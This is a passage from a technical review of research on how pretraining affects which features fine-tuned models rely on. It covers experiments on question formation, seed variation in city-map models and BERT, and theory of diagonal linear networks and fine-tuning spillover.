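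The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words also changes the kind of text, because the public RoBERTa's pretraining included news and web pages as well. The comparison among the smaller corpora is cleaner, though Warstadt and colleagues allowed smaller networks for less text. The models' preferences also varied between superficial features: most models ignored sentence length even without any separating sentences, but they strongly favoured capitalisation.

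### Turning statements into questions

A classifier can sometimes succeed by noticing which word sequences are common, but producing a whole sentence is harder. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (Mueller, Frank and colleagues, 2022) tested models on turning statements into yes-or-no questions. In every training question, the auxiliary verb that moved to the front was both the first auxiliary in the statement and the main clause's auxiliary, so the questions fit either rule. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten." Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives a question beginning "Has my unicorn", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Hasn't my unicorn that amused the yaks has eaten?" A second task, turning active sentences into passive ones, was similarly ambiguous between moving the object and moving the second noun.

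Mueller and colleagues compared T5, BART and their multilingual versions with small networks that had no pretraining. All the models did well on new sentences of the kinds in the training data, and each got at least 95% of its English outputs exactly right. The table shows how often each model moved the correct English word when the two rules disagreed.

| Model | Questions | Passives |
|---|---|---|
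| One-layer LSTM, no pretraining | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| One-layer transformer, no pretraining | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| T5 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| BART | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Multilingual T5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Multilingual BART | 0.59 | 0.80 |

The pretrained models are also much deeper and larger, which could itself explain the difference. To check, Mueller and colleagues replaced the models' weights with random ones and fine-tuned them for up to 500 passes through the data. None ever exceeded 0.50 accuracy on questions or 0.30 on passives, and almost none of their full sentences were correct. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce the grammatical rule. These large networks did not consistently follow the word-order rule either, possibly because 100,000 examples are too few for networks of that size, and it remains unknown what they would do with enough data.

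Multilingual T5 more likely acquired a general sensitivity to sentence structure during pretraining than memorised worked examples. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million English sentences from its pretraining text for a statement next to the matching question, with two different auxiliaries in each. They found 13 such pairs, and both rules gave the right question in all 13. They estimated that the model's whole pretraining would have included about two pairs that distinguish the rules.

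The kind of text matters as well as the amount. In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) pretrained T5-style networks on either 5 million words of speech addressed to children or about 10 million words of Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them all on the same question task. Child-directed speech gave better results in all eight network designs they tried. The design that did best with it reached an accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.46 when pretrained on Wikipedia. Networks needed 100 million words of general web text or Wikipedia's simplified edition, or 1 billion words of ordinary Wikipedia, to pass 0.50. Mueller and Linzen suggest that short sentences and a small, repetitive vocabulary make grammatical structure easier to learn. Adding child-directed speech to 100 million words of Wikipedia or web text brought no improvement.

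However, they pretrained each network only once per corpus, so some of the differences between corpora may come from chance in pretraining. Oddly, the network that scored 0.46 after pretraining on 10 million words of Wikipedia scored only 0.27 after 100 million in the next experiment. The 100-million-word network also moved the correct noun in 98% of passives, so the same pretraining can favour a grammatical rule on one task and a word-order rule on another.

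### Equal loss, unequal results

A new pretraining seed changes only the initial weights and the order of the text. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reported that models with almost the same pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks, but the models it compared differed in training length, training algorithm or size. Yang and Park varied only the seed across their 278 city models, and accuracy on questions mixing the two regions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

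Each city appears in the pretraining text as an arbitrary number, never with its coordinates. A model must work out the map from seven kinds of geometric statement, such as one giving the distance between two numbered cities as 728. In the angle task used for fine-tuning, an answer within 10° counts as correct. Guessing at random would score 0.06, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park required a score above 0.205 for real generalization, and 216 of the 278 models did not reach it. The median accuracy on new questions confined to one region was 0.89, so most of the models that failed had learned the fine-tuning task quite well.

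Pretraining loss poorly predicted which models would succeed. Models with lower loss tended to have higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.41), but the 27 models with the lowest loss included only two of the 15 best. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point where each first reached the same loss, accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

They then pretrained models with every combination of initial weights and text order from ten seeds, to see whether either one explained success. A seed's original performance did not predict how well its initial weights worked with other text orders, or how well its text order worked with other initial weights. The initial weights from the most successful original seed averaged 0.15 with the other nine text orders. Good results seem to depend on the combination of weights and order, although each combination had only one pretraining run.

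### Supplying a map and copying one

If the models differ because some have formed a better map of the cities, giving a model a correct map should help. Yang and Park used a learned linear transformation to convert each city's true coordinates into a 128-dimensional vector, then added it to the model's activations wherever the city's number ended, at every layer after the first. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they gave each city the coordinates of some other city, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the benefit came from the correct geometry and not just from having a consistent signal for each city.

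The coordinates remained available during fine-tuning and testing, and performance fell to chance or below when Yang and Park removed them at test time. The result shows that a correct map is sufficient for this task, but they supplied that map, whereas ordinary pretraining would have to build it. The experiment used a separate version of the set-up, so its scores can be compared only with each other.

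A second intervention copied the representation of one of the three best models, the teacher, into two poor ones. The procedure, called representation distillation, penalises the recipient for differing from the teacher:

*L* = ‖*h*₅(*x*; recipient) − *h*₅(*x*; teacher)‖².

Here *h*₅(*x*) is the model's activations after the fifth of its six layers when it processes text *x*. The recipient trained with this penalty first on ordinary pretraining text, which contained none of the new angle questions, and then during fine-tuning. For comparison, Yang and Park also trained the recipients to match the teacher's next-character predictions, which copies its behaviour but not its activations.

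| Treatment of the poor models | First recipient | Second recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Copy the teacher's behaviour | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Copy its representation, then fine-tune normally | 0.20, falling to 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Copy its representation, then limit how fast the recipient's own representation changes | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Copy its representation and keep the teacher penalty during fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.27 |

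The recipients' top prediction already matched the teacher's 81% of the time before the copying, and it matched 83% to 84% of the time afterwards. Two models can make similar predictions about the pretraining text and still differ in what they can learn next.

The middle rows of the table weaken the conclusion somewhat. When Yang and Park changed the representation first and then fine-tuned normally, most of the gain disappeared. The successful version also changes fine-tuning, since the teacher's activations keep guiding the recipient. Limiting how much the representation changes during fine-tuning can't explain the gain by itself, because doing so with the original representations left both recipients at about 0.10. The experiment is good evidence that the representation affects generalization, but weaker evidence that the representation at the end of pretraining determines the outcome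 regardless of fine-tuning.

Copying also recovered only part of the difference. The recipients reached 0.28 and 0.27, well short of the best original models. With a different teacher and eight recipients, seven rose to between 0.27 and 0.35, and the eighth reached only 0.20.

### Regions that pretraining never connected

Yang and Park also pretrained models on text in which no statement mentioned both a city in the Americas and a city elsewhere. These models formed two separate maps with no fixed position relative to each other. None of the 30 fine-tuning runs passed the threshold of 0.205 on mixed questions.

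Yang and Park tried supplying the missing statements later by training such models on all seven kinds of statement, with cities from both regions, before fine-tuning them on the angle task. None of the 25 runs met the success threshold. The two maps spread into each other but did not merge. The true success rate could be as high as 11%, and a much longer period of extra training might have worked better. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning can easily build whatever pretraining left out.

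Representation distillation did join the maps. With a teacher whose pretraining had mixed the regions, accuracy rose to 0.32, compared with 0.08 for both ordinary fine-tuning and copied behaviour, even though the fine-tuning questions still covered only one region at a time. So the network could hold a joint map, but ordinary training on the missing statements had not produced one.

### Fine-tuning under a restraint

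Most of the models that generalized poorly still answered questions within one region correctly. Yang and Park suspected that these models did so by reshaping their representations to fit the training examples. Models whose weights changed more during fine-tuning tended to generalize worse (a correlation of −0.40), which supports this explanation.

To test the idea, they fine-tuned all the models again with representation regularization, which penalizes moving the layer-5 activations away from the model's own recent ones. They reset the reference activations periodically, so the representation could still change, but only slowly. Many of the poor models could no longer learn even their training questions. Accuracy within one region had been high for most models but now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

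This suggests that a developer could test whether a model will generalize by fine-tuning it under the penalty and checking whether it still learns the task. In the city world, a cut-off of 0.70 on questions from one region separated the models that generalized from those that did not, with a score of 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test needs no out-of-distribution examples, which are usually the hardest to obtain. So far it has worked on one artificial task, whose correct solution needs no change to the map. On a task that requires new features, a model might fail the test and still generalize well.

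The penalty helped only models that already had a good representation. Two such models finished at 0.31 to 0.35 with it and 0.25 to 0.27 without it, while a model with a poor representation stayed below 0.10 either way. A strong penalty tied permanently to the pretrained activations made the same two models worse. In a related trial on four models, regularization reduced forgetting of the pretraining tasks in one and made no difference in the other three.

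The penalty also helps explain which teachers are useful. When Yang and Park copied each of 274 models into the same poor recipient, the recipient's accuracy rose with the teacher's accuracy under regularization (a correlation of 0.70). In a shorter trial with 29 teachers, the recipient's accuracy did not rise with the teacher's accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning can spoil a good representation, so it may hide which models had one.

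### The same operation on language models

*PolyPythias* (2025) is the nearest equivalent in real language models. It provides ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes of the openly available Pythia models, and finds that language modelling is largely stable across random seeds, with some exceptions. Yang and Park used the versions with 160 million and 410 million parameters.

The experiment used 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, all invented. The fine-tuning text stated which city each person lived in and which country each city belonged to. For 240 of the people, it also included a question about which country they lived in, along with the answer. The test used the same question for the other 160, so the model had to combine two facts it had learned separately. Chance accuracy was 0.05. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy across the ten seeds ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 in the smaller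 model and from 0.30 to 0.54 in the larger one.

Yang and Park then copied the representations of stronger seeds into weaker seeds. As a control, they held the weak model to its own representation in the same way.

| Recipient | Ordinary fine-tuning | Held to its own representation | Held to the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, layer 10 of 12 | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.403 |
| 410M, first recipient, layers 20 and 22 of 24 | 0.278 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.47–0.56 |
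| 410M, second recipient, layers 20 and 22 of 24 | 0.370 | 0.31–0.37 | 0.48–0.55 |

The ranges for the larger model cover two teachers, two layers and three penalty strengths. In 22 of the 24 combinations, every run with the teacher's representation beat every control run. Copying the teacher's behaviour raised agreement with the teacher on the next token to between 92% and 96%, but test accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

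The effect depended on where and how strongly Yang and Park applied the penalty. Applying it at layer 2 of the smaller model produced no transfer, and applying it at layer 16 of the larger one improved little on the control. An earlier trial on the larger model, with shallower layers and stronger penalties, had done no better than the control and sometimes clearly worse. They also scored each run by its best result over 24 evaluations, which inflates the scores in every condition. As in the city experiments, the teacher remained active throughout fine-tuning. The results support the idea that the representation influences generalization in real language models, but they come from small models and a single artificial task.

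### Looking for the property that matters

Yang and Park tried ten measures on the pretrained city models to see whether they could predict how the models would generalize. The measures of the map's shape, such as how well the coordinates of one region could be decoded using the other, had correlations of at most 0.16 with accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning.

The most useful measure for picking out good models was a linear probe for the answer. Before any fine-tuning, Yang and Park gave each model angle questions and tried to read the correct angle from its activations at the point where it would answer. The 10% of models with the best probe results included seven of the 15 best generalizers, compared with one or two expected by chance. Probe results had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy after regularized fine-tuning, but only 0.32 after ordinary fine-tuning, where they explained about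 a tenth of the variation.

Measures of how well the answer could be read from the representation predicted more than measures of the map's geometry, which fits the extractability account. However, none of the ten measures was a description length, and even the best missed more than half of the good models. Yang and Park can change the outcome by changing the representation, but they can't yet identify which property of the representation is responsible.

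### How much the fine-tuning seed can change

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT from the same weights. On the group of test sentence pairs where accuracy varied most, the copies scored between 5% and 55%. In these pairs, all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, but the first does not imply the second. This spread is as wide as the one Yang and Park got by changing the pretraining seed 278 times, and it seems to contradict their finding that the pretraining seed matters far more than the fine-tuning seed.

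McCoy and colleagues varied only fine-tuning, so they couldn't compare its effect with that of pretraining, but they conjectured that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation further. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, confirmed this with 25 BERT models pretrained from different seeds. They tested fine-tuned copies on HANS, the collection that contains the swapped sentences, using only pairs in which the shared words wrongly suggest an implication. Two copies of the same pretrained model disagreed 11.7% of the time, and copies of different pretrained models disagreed 18.1% of the time. About two-thirds of the disagreement therefore occurred without any change to pretraining.

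A more direct comparison is possible with figures from D'Amour and colleagues, who fine-tuned each of five large BERT models 20 times. They report an *F* statistic, which compares the variation between pretrained models with the variation among fine-tuned copies of one model. With *n* fine-tuning runs for each pretrained model, the estimated share of the variation due to the pretraining seed is

share = (*F* − 1) / (*F* − 1 + *n*).

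For the seven city models with fourteen runs each, *F* is 125, and the share is 124/138, or 90%. This is the figure Yang and Park report. They had chosen those seven to span good and bad results, which inflates the share, so they repeated the analysis with 43 models picked at random. The same formula gives these values for the tests of D'Amour and colleagues:

| Test | *F* | Runs per pretrained model | Share due to pretraining seed |
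|---|---|---|---|
| City angles, 7 chosen models | 125 | 14 | 90% |
| City angles, 43 random models | 28.9 | 10 | 74% |
| Implication, with spelling errors | 25.1 | 20 | 55% |
| Implication, with irrelevant negation | 19.6 | 20 | 48% |
| Gender stereotypes in resolving pronouns | 7.9 | 20 | 26% |
| HANS | 4.95 | 20 | 16% |

The language figures are rough because they come from only five pretrained models. They suggest that the studies agree about the facts but examined tasks on which the relative effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds differ. Both seeds matter throughout the table, but the pretraining seed dominates for the cities and the fine-tuning seed for HANS.

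Part of the difference may come from what the fine-tuning seed controls. Yang and Park kept the pretrained output layer and varied only the order of the examples. With BERT, the seed also set the random initial weights of a new classifier, so more could vary between runs.

How much the runs vary also depends on the starting point. One good city model scored between 0.32 and 0.36 over its fourteen runs, and a bad one between 0.05 and 0.10, but a model near the bar ranged from 0.09 to 0.31. BERT shows a similar contrast between types of sentence. All 100 copies scored between 0% and 4% on passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers", but their accuracies ranged from 4% to 76% on sentences with an added prepositional phrase. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies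 that used grammar and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. BERT's pretrained weights may be close to the boundary between the two basins, so a small difference in fine-tuning could decide which one a copy enters.

The HANS result is weak evidence about how much pretraining can matter, because a new seed changes pretraining very little. Warstadt and colleagues made larger changes, and these moved the models' preferences in a consistent direction, which there is no reason to expect from a new seed.

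## Mathematical models of how pretraining favours some features

Yang and Park could not identify which property of a representation affects how a fine-tuned model generalizes. Mathematicians can identify it in a network simple enough to solve exactly, where it is the size of the weight that pretraining leaves on each feature. Such a network is very different from a language model, but it shows step by step how pretraining can make a model favour one of two features that fit the labels equally well.

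### A coefficient made from two weights

An ordinary linear model multiplies each input dimension by a coefficient β and adds up the results. A diagonal linear network computes the same kind of function, but each coefficient is the product of a first-layer weight *w* and a second-layer weight *v*. Each input dimension stands for one feature and has its own two weights, so features don't mix before the final sum.

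If both weights started at zero, neither would ever move, because the gradient of each is proportional to the other. Researchers therefore give every feature two pairs of weights with opposite signs:

β = *w*₊*v*₊ − *w*₋*v*₋.

When the two pairs start out equal, β starts at zero although the weights do not.

Multiplying the two layers' weights together to form each coefficient doesn't change which functions the network can represent. It does change how the network learns, because a coefficient with large weights responds more strongly to the same training errors than one with small weights. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) derives which solution training reaches when both layers start with equal weights. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to layers that start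 with different weights.

### Why training ends at the smallest penalty

Suppose there are more features than training examples, so that many sets of coefficients fit the labels perfectly. The following argument shows which set gradient descent finds, assuming squared error, extremely small steps and training until the error is zero.

1. The training errors exert a pull *g* on each feature's coefficient: the sum, over all examples, of the remaining error times the feature's value. The coefficient then changes at a rate of *g* times the sum of the squares of its four weights.
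2. That sum of squares always equals √(*k* + 4β²), where √*k* is its value at the start. So √*k* is the feature's starting speed, the rate at which its coefficient first responds to a pull of 1.
3. Dividing the rate of change of β by √(*k* + 4β²) leaves just *g*. The result of this division is also the rate of change of ½ arcsinh(2β/√*k*), where arcsinh is a function that grows like a straight line near zero and like a logarithm further out.
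4. Adding up over the whole of training gives ½ arcsinh(2β/√*k*) = Σ ν*x*. Here *x* is the feature's value in a training example and ν is the error that this example accumulated during training. Each example has a single ν, which is the same for every feature.
5. Now let *q* be the function whose slope is ½ arcsinh(2β/√*k*). The equation in step 4 is the standard condition for the smallest possible total of *q*(β) over all features, among coefficients that fit the examples. Because *q* is bowl-shaped, only one set of coefficients meets the condition.

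Gradient descent therefore ends at the solution with the smallest penalty, although nobody added a penalty to the training objective. Written out, the penalty for one feature is

*q*(β) = (√*k*/4) × [1 − √(1 + 4β²/*k*) + (2β/√*k*) arcsinh(2β/√*k*)].

The penalty's shape depends on how β compares with √*k*. When β is much smaller, *q* is close to β²/(2√*k*), so the penalty is a weighted sum of squares that penalizes features with a high starting speed less. When β is much larger, *q* is almost proportional to the size of β. For example, a network might be able to fit the labels either with one feature at a coefficient of 1 or with ten features at 0.2 each. If all the features have the same *k*, the sum of squares is lower for the ten features (0.4 versus 1), but the sum of sizes is lower for the single feature (1 versus 2). The second penalty therefore favours sparse solutions, in which most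 coefficients are zero.

Woodworth and colleagues found that if only *r* of *d* features matter, the sparse penalty can find them with on the order of *r* log *d* examples, while the squared penalty needs on the order of *d*. They also found that the squared penalty is easier to reach. Moderately large starting weights are enough for it, but the fully sparse penalty can require exponentially small starting weights, which may be impractical to train.

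### How pretraining sets the penalty for each feature

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so if the starting weights determine the penalty, pretraining can determine it too. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) derived the penalty for networks that begin pretraining with near-zero weights. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) extended the derivation to a wide range of starting weights.

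In this set-up, the network first learns the pretraining task perfectly. Before fine-tuning, the experimenter keeps the first-layer weights and resets every second-layer weight to the same value γ, much as a developer might attach a new classifier to a pretrained model. The experimenter also makes the two pathways equal again, which returns all coefficients to zero.

Their Theorem 4.1 concerns what happens next. Among all the coefficients that fit the fine-tuning data exactly, gradient descent finds those with the smallest total of *q*(β), and each feature's *k* depends on its pretrained coefficient *p*. With γ = 0,

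√*k* = 2*c*(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (*p*/*c*)²)).

The other two quantities describe the weights before pretraining. The absolute scale *c* is *w*² + *v*², and the relative scale λ is (*w*² − *v*²)/(*w*² + *v*²). The relative scale ranges from −1, when all the weight is in the second layer, to 1, when it is all in the first. A positive γ adds the same amount to √*k* for every feature.

A feature that the pretraining task used heavily therefore starts fine-tuning with a higher speed, and a solution that relies on it has a lower penalty. If *c* is tiny, √*k* is 2(1 + λ)|*p*|, which is proportional to the size of the pretrained coefficient. If *c* is very large, √*k* is about 4*c*(1 + λ) for every feature, and the effect of pretraining disappears.

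### Two features that always agree

Suppose two features have the same value in every fine-tuning example, as "the" and the "-ing" verb did in the cat sentences. Every positive example has both features and the label 1, so any coefficients with β₁ + β₂ = 1 fit the data. Let the pretrained magnitudes be 9 for the first feature and 1 for the second.

When the fine-tuned coefficients are small compared with the pretrained ones, and *c* is tiny, the penalty is proportional to

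β₁²/9 + β₂²/1.

Replacing β₂ with 1 − β₁ and setting the slope to zero gives β₁/9 = 1 − β₁, so β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.1. The penalty is then 0.1, compared with 0.28 for an equal split and 1 for relying on the second feature alone. After fine-tuning, the output is 0.9 for an input with only the first feature and 0.1 for an input with only the second, so with a cut-off at 0.5 the network classifies by the first feature.

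The earlier example with frozen layers follows the same rule. Signals of size 2 and 1 led to outputs of 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1, or 2² to 1². Lippl and Lindsey note that linear probing on a diagonal network implements this weighted sum of squares exactly.

Under the fully sparse penalty, the total is |β₁| + |β₂|, which equals 1 for every split without negative coefficients, whether 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.5 and 0.5, so this penalty favours neither feature. An actual network never quite reaches the sparse limit, however, and the exact penalty in Theorem 4.1 favours one particular split. At its minimum the slopes for the two features are equal, so 2β₁/√*k*₁ = 2β₂/√*k*₂ and the coefficients are in the ratio √*k*₁ to √*k*₂. For tiny *c* this ratio is still 9 to 1, even when λ is so close to −1 that the penalty is almost sparse.

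A larger *c* does weaken the preference. The formula gives these splits for the same two features, with γ = 0:

| Absolute scale *c* | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the ratio between the features matters in this calculation, as Lovering and colleagues assumed when they divided one description length by the other. But the pretrained coefficient measures how much the pretraining task relied on a feature, not the feature's description length. This is closer to the strength of representation that Lampinen, Chan and Hermann measured.

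The two-feature network also fails to reproduce the finding that real models needed more counterexamples when the target was harder to extract. In the network, a single counterexample, with only the first feature and the label 0, forces β₁ to 0 and β₂ to 1 regardless of pretraining. The difference might be due to two possibilities that the calculation leaves out. Training may stop before the error reaches zero, or a real model may use other features to fit a few counterexamples and keep most of its reliance on the first.

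### Reusing features and selecting a few of them

Features usually disagree on some examples, and then the shape of the penalty matters as well as the ratio of starting speeds. Anguita and colleagues describe the shape with two measures from Lippl and Lindsey. The ℓ-order is the percentage by which the penalty rises when the fine-tuned coefficient rises by 1%. It is 1 for the sparse penalty and 2 for the squared one. Pretraining dependence is the percentage change in the penalty when the pretrained coefficient rises by 1%. It is 0 if pretraining has no influence and −1 if doubling the pretrained coefficient halves the penalty.

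Anguita and colleagues prove that the sum of the pretraining dependence and the ℓ-order always lies between 1 and 2. A developer therefore cannot get both a strong preference for pretrained features (a dependence of −1) and a strong preference for using few of them (an ℓ-order of 1), because these add up to 0. Full dependence on pretraining is possible only with the squared penalty, and a fully sparse penalty cannot depend on pretraining at all. In the case that Lippl and Lindsey studied, the sum is always exactly 1, which they call a conservation law.

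The starting weights place a network in one of four regimes. "Lazy" means fine-tuning hardly changes the features, and "rich" means it reshapes them.

| Regime | Penalty for one feature | Where it occurs | Fine-tuning task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, pretraining-dependent | β² divided by the size of *p* | *c* near 0, λ near 1 | Uses the same features as pretraining |
| Rich, pretraining-independent | Size of β | λ near −1, γ near 0 | Uses a few features that pretraining did not |
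| Lazy, pretraining-independent | β² | *c* or γ very large | Gains nothing from pretraining |
| Rich, pretraining-dependent | Intermediate | Small *c* and γ, intermediate λ | Uses a small part of the pretrained features |

To find out which regime generalizes best, Anguita and colleagues calculated the expected error on tasks with randomly chosen relevant features. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and checked its predictions against simulated networks with 5,000 input dimensions. The pretraining task used 10% of the features. When the fine-tuning task used all of the same features, lowering λ increased the error because it weakened the network's useful dependence on pretraining. When the fine-tuning task used only a tenth of them, lowering λ reduced the error. Lowering λ could also reduce the error with complete overlap if there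 was too little pretraining data for the network to learn the pretraining task accurately, because the network could then correct more of its earlier errors.

Fine-tuning can still learn features that pretraining did not use. Lippl and Lindsey simulated pairs of tasks with forty relevant features each, of which twenty or thirty were shared. Fine-tuning did better than training from scratch or linear probing, so it must have reused the shared features and learned new ones. But every feature in a diagonal network is an input dimension, so the network only has to give it weight, whereas a language model would have to construct a grammatical feature from many words.

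Lippl and Lindsey also studied a more realistic network, with a single hidden layer of units that can each combine several inputs. Fine-tuning this network can rotate a feature as well as strengthen it, and the penalty also depends on how far the feature turns. Pretraining helped even when the new features were only similar to the old ones, provided that their magnitudes were comparable. For these networks, though, they assumed rather than proved that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest total change in the weights.

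### The test on image classifiers

Anguita and colleagues tried to reproduce the effects of the starting weights in ResNet-18, an image classification network. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, and fine-tuned it to distinguish the remaining two. According to the main text, they repeated this for fifty random splits of the classes, but the appendix gives thirty random seeds for each plot.

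They changed one quantity at a time:

- To imitate a lower λ, they made the initial weights smaller everywhere except in the last stage of the network and the classifier. This improved accuracy after fine-tuning.
- To imitate a higher *c*, they enlarged all the initial weights. Accuracy fell.
- To imitate a lower γ, they shrank the final classifier after pretraining. Accuracy improved, but only when the number of fine-tuning examples was neither very small nor very large.

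The effects went in the direction the theory predicts, but the networks did not always rank in the predicted order when Anguita and colleagues varied the scale of the early layers. The differences that broke the order were not statistically significant. The team suggests that the weight scale may also have affected how the optimizer worked. This is quite likely in a ResNet, because batch normalization rescales the activations between layers, which cancels much of the effect of changing the weights' size. Shrinking the weights then mainly makes each training step larger relative to the weights.

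Smaller early layers still helped when fine-tuning used photographs of house numbers, a 60/40 split of the classes, or a different optimizer, though the benefit was somewhat weaker with the different optimizer. Smaller initial embeddings also generally helped a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic. After fine-tuning, the ResNet's last-layer representation had fewer effective dimensions and shared most of them with the pretrained representation, as expected in the rich, pretraining-dependent regime.

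The theory can't yet explain differences between architectures. In a similar experiment, Lippl and Lindsey found that shrinking all the weights between pretraining and fine-tuning helped a ResNet, but either shrinking or enlarging them hurt a vision transformer. They suggest that the transformer was already in the best regime.

These experiments measure how accurately a network learns two new classes from limited data. They don't include two features that both predict the same labels, so they test the theory's account of transfer but not its prediction about which feature the network will rely on. Anguita and colleagues also didn't control how many pretrained features the new classes needed.

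### How a local edit spreads

The penalty determines which solution fine-tuning finds. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much that solution must change the model's outputs on inputs outside the fine-tuning data. The bound applies to a much wider class of models than diagonal networks.

A model's parameters can be written as one long list θ. For each input, the Jacobian *J* is a list of the same length that gives how much the output would change if each parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent on a set of examples moves the parameters along a combination of those examples' Jacobians, and the set of all such combinations is the fine-tuning tangent space. With *m* examples and one output, this space has at most *m* dimensions, while the model may have billions of parameters.

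Now take some other population of inputs, on which the developer may not have wanted any change. Tangent-space overlap measures how strongly movement within the tangent space affects the outputs there. For each direction of length 1 in the tangent space, one computes the average squared change in output over the population. The smallest of these averages is the square of the overlap, written γ_ov². (It has nothing to do with the γ in the diagonal network.)

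Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half the average squared change in output over the population. In a linear model, the bound takes only four steps:

1. Let *r* be the list of initial errors on the fine-tuning examples. To fit them, the parameter change Δ must alter the outputs on those examples by exactly the amount of the errors, so ‖*r*‖ is also the size of the required edit.
2. If σ is the largest change in those outputs that a parameter change of length 1 can produce, then Δ must have a length of at least ‖*r*‖/σ.
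3. Gradient descent keeps Δ inside the tangent space, where a change of length ‖Δ‖ produces an average squared output change of at least γ_ov²‖Δ‖² on the other population.
4. Combining the two inequalities gives

spillover ≥ ½ (γ_ov ‖*r*‖ / σ)².

The example with frozen layers also illustrates this, with signals of 3 and 1 for the two features. The single training example has both features, so its Jacobian is (3, 1). Its label is 1, and gradient descent moves in the direction of the Jacobian until the output is 1, which gives Δ = (0.3, 0.1).

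An input with only the first feature has the Jacobian (3, 0), so its output rises to 0.9. An input with only the second has the Jacobian (0, 1), so its output rises to 0.1. These outputs match the diagonal network's because the squared signals are 9 and 1. For a population of inputs with only the first feature, γ_ov² is 8.1 and σ² is 10, so the bound is 0.405, which is half of 0.9². For inputs with only the second feature, the bound and the spillover are both 0.005. Pretraining affects the spillover through the Jacobians. The more strongly the pretrained layers represent a feature, the more the edit spreads to other inputs that have it.

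Spillover in this sense is not always harmful, since the change to 0.9 is successful generalization if the first feature is the target and an error if it is spurious. The bound gives only the size of the change, not whether it is helpful or harmful. Awasthi and colleagues offer it as a possible explanation for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour, but say this needs a more detailed study of real language models.

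### Why small parameter changes don't prevent side effects

Keeping the parameters close to their pretrained values does not necessarily prevent side effects. In the example, multiplying both signals by ten, to 30 and 10, shrinks the required parameter change to a tenth of its size, (0.03, 0.01), but leaves the outputs on new inputs at 0.9 and 0.1. In the bound, γ_ov and σ both grow tenfold and cancel out.

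An explicit penalty on parameter movement doesn't help either when there is only one training example, because it shrinks Δ without changing its direction. The developer can therefore reduce the side effect only by weakening the intended edit. If the penalty halves the intended change from 1 to 0.5, it also halves the change for inputs with only the first feature, from 0.9 to 0.45.

Awasthi and colleagues tested this with small models, the most complex of which had one attention layer followed by a small network. They pretrained each model on two artificial populations, A and B, then changed the labels of 8 to 100 examples from A, fine-tuned on those, and measured how much the outputs on B changed. Inputs from each population lay close to a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many of the six dimensions the populations shared. In the attention model, with 32 fine-tuning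 examples, the average squared change on B rose from 0.006 when the populations shared no dimensions to 0.149 when they shared all six. In a linear model, it rose from 0.003 to 0.156. Adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights greatly reduced how far the attention model's weights moved, but the outputs on B still changed substantially when the populations shared many dimensions.

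Awasthi and colleagues ran a further experiment to rule out the idea that an edit affects only nearby inputs. They gave B the same average as A but a wider spread, and spillover on B grew as its inputs became more distant. This contradicts a simple account based on distance, but the result follows partly from the setup, because in a linear model doubling the size of an input doubles any change the edit makes to its output.

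*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* similarly reports that models whose parameters moved about equally far during narrow fine-tuning can differ greatly in how well they keep their broader abilities. It also found that many methods for stabilizing training mainly slowed the model's progress along a curve relating task performance to general performance, and did little to change the curve itself.

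### How nearly linear language models are

Real models are not linear, and their Jacobians change during training. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the bound still holds, up to a constant factor, if the Jacobians change slowly near the pretrained weights and the initial errors are small enough. The proof also assumes squared error, plain gradient descent, and far fewer examples than parameters. The overlap is set by the least influential direction in the tangent space, so adding an example can lower it but never raise it. A language model has many outputs for every token, so even a modest dataset involves many directions. If any of them has no effect on the other population, the bound falls to zero, although the actual spillover may be large.

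In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) measured how far fine-tuning departs from a linear approximation. They fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter RoBERTa with LoRA and added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. The table gives results for two tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical and whether film reviews are positive.

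| Task | Penalty strength | Parameter movement | Distance from linear model's outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| Grammar | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
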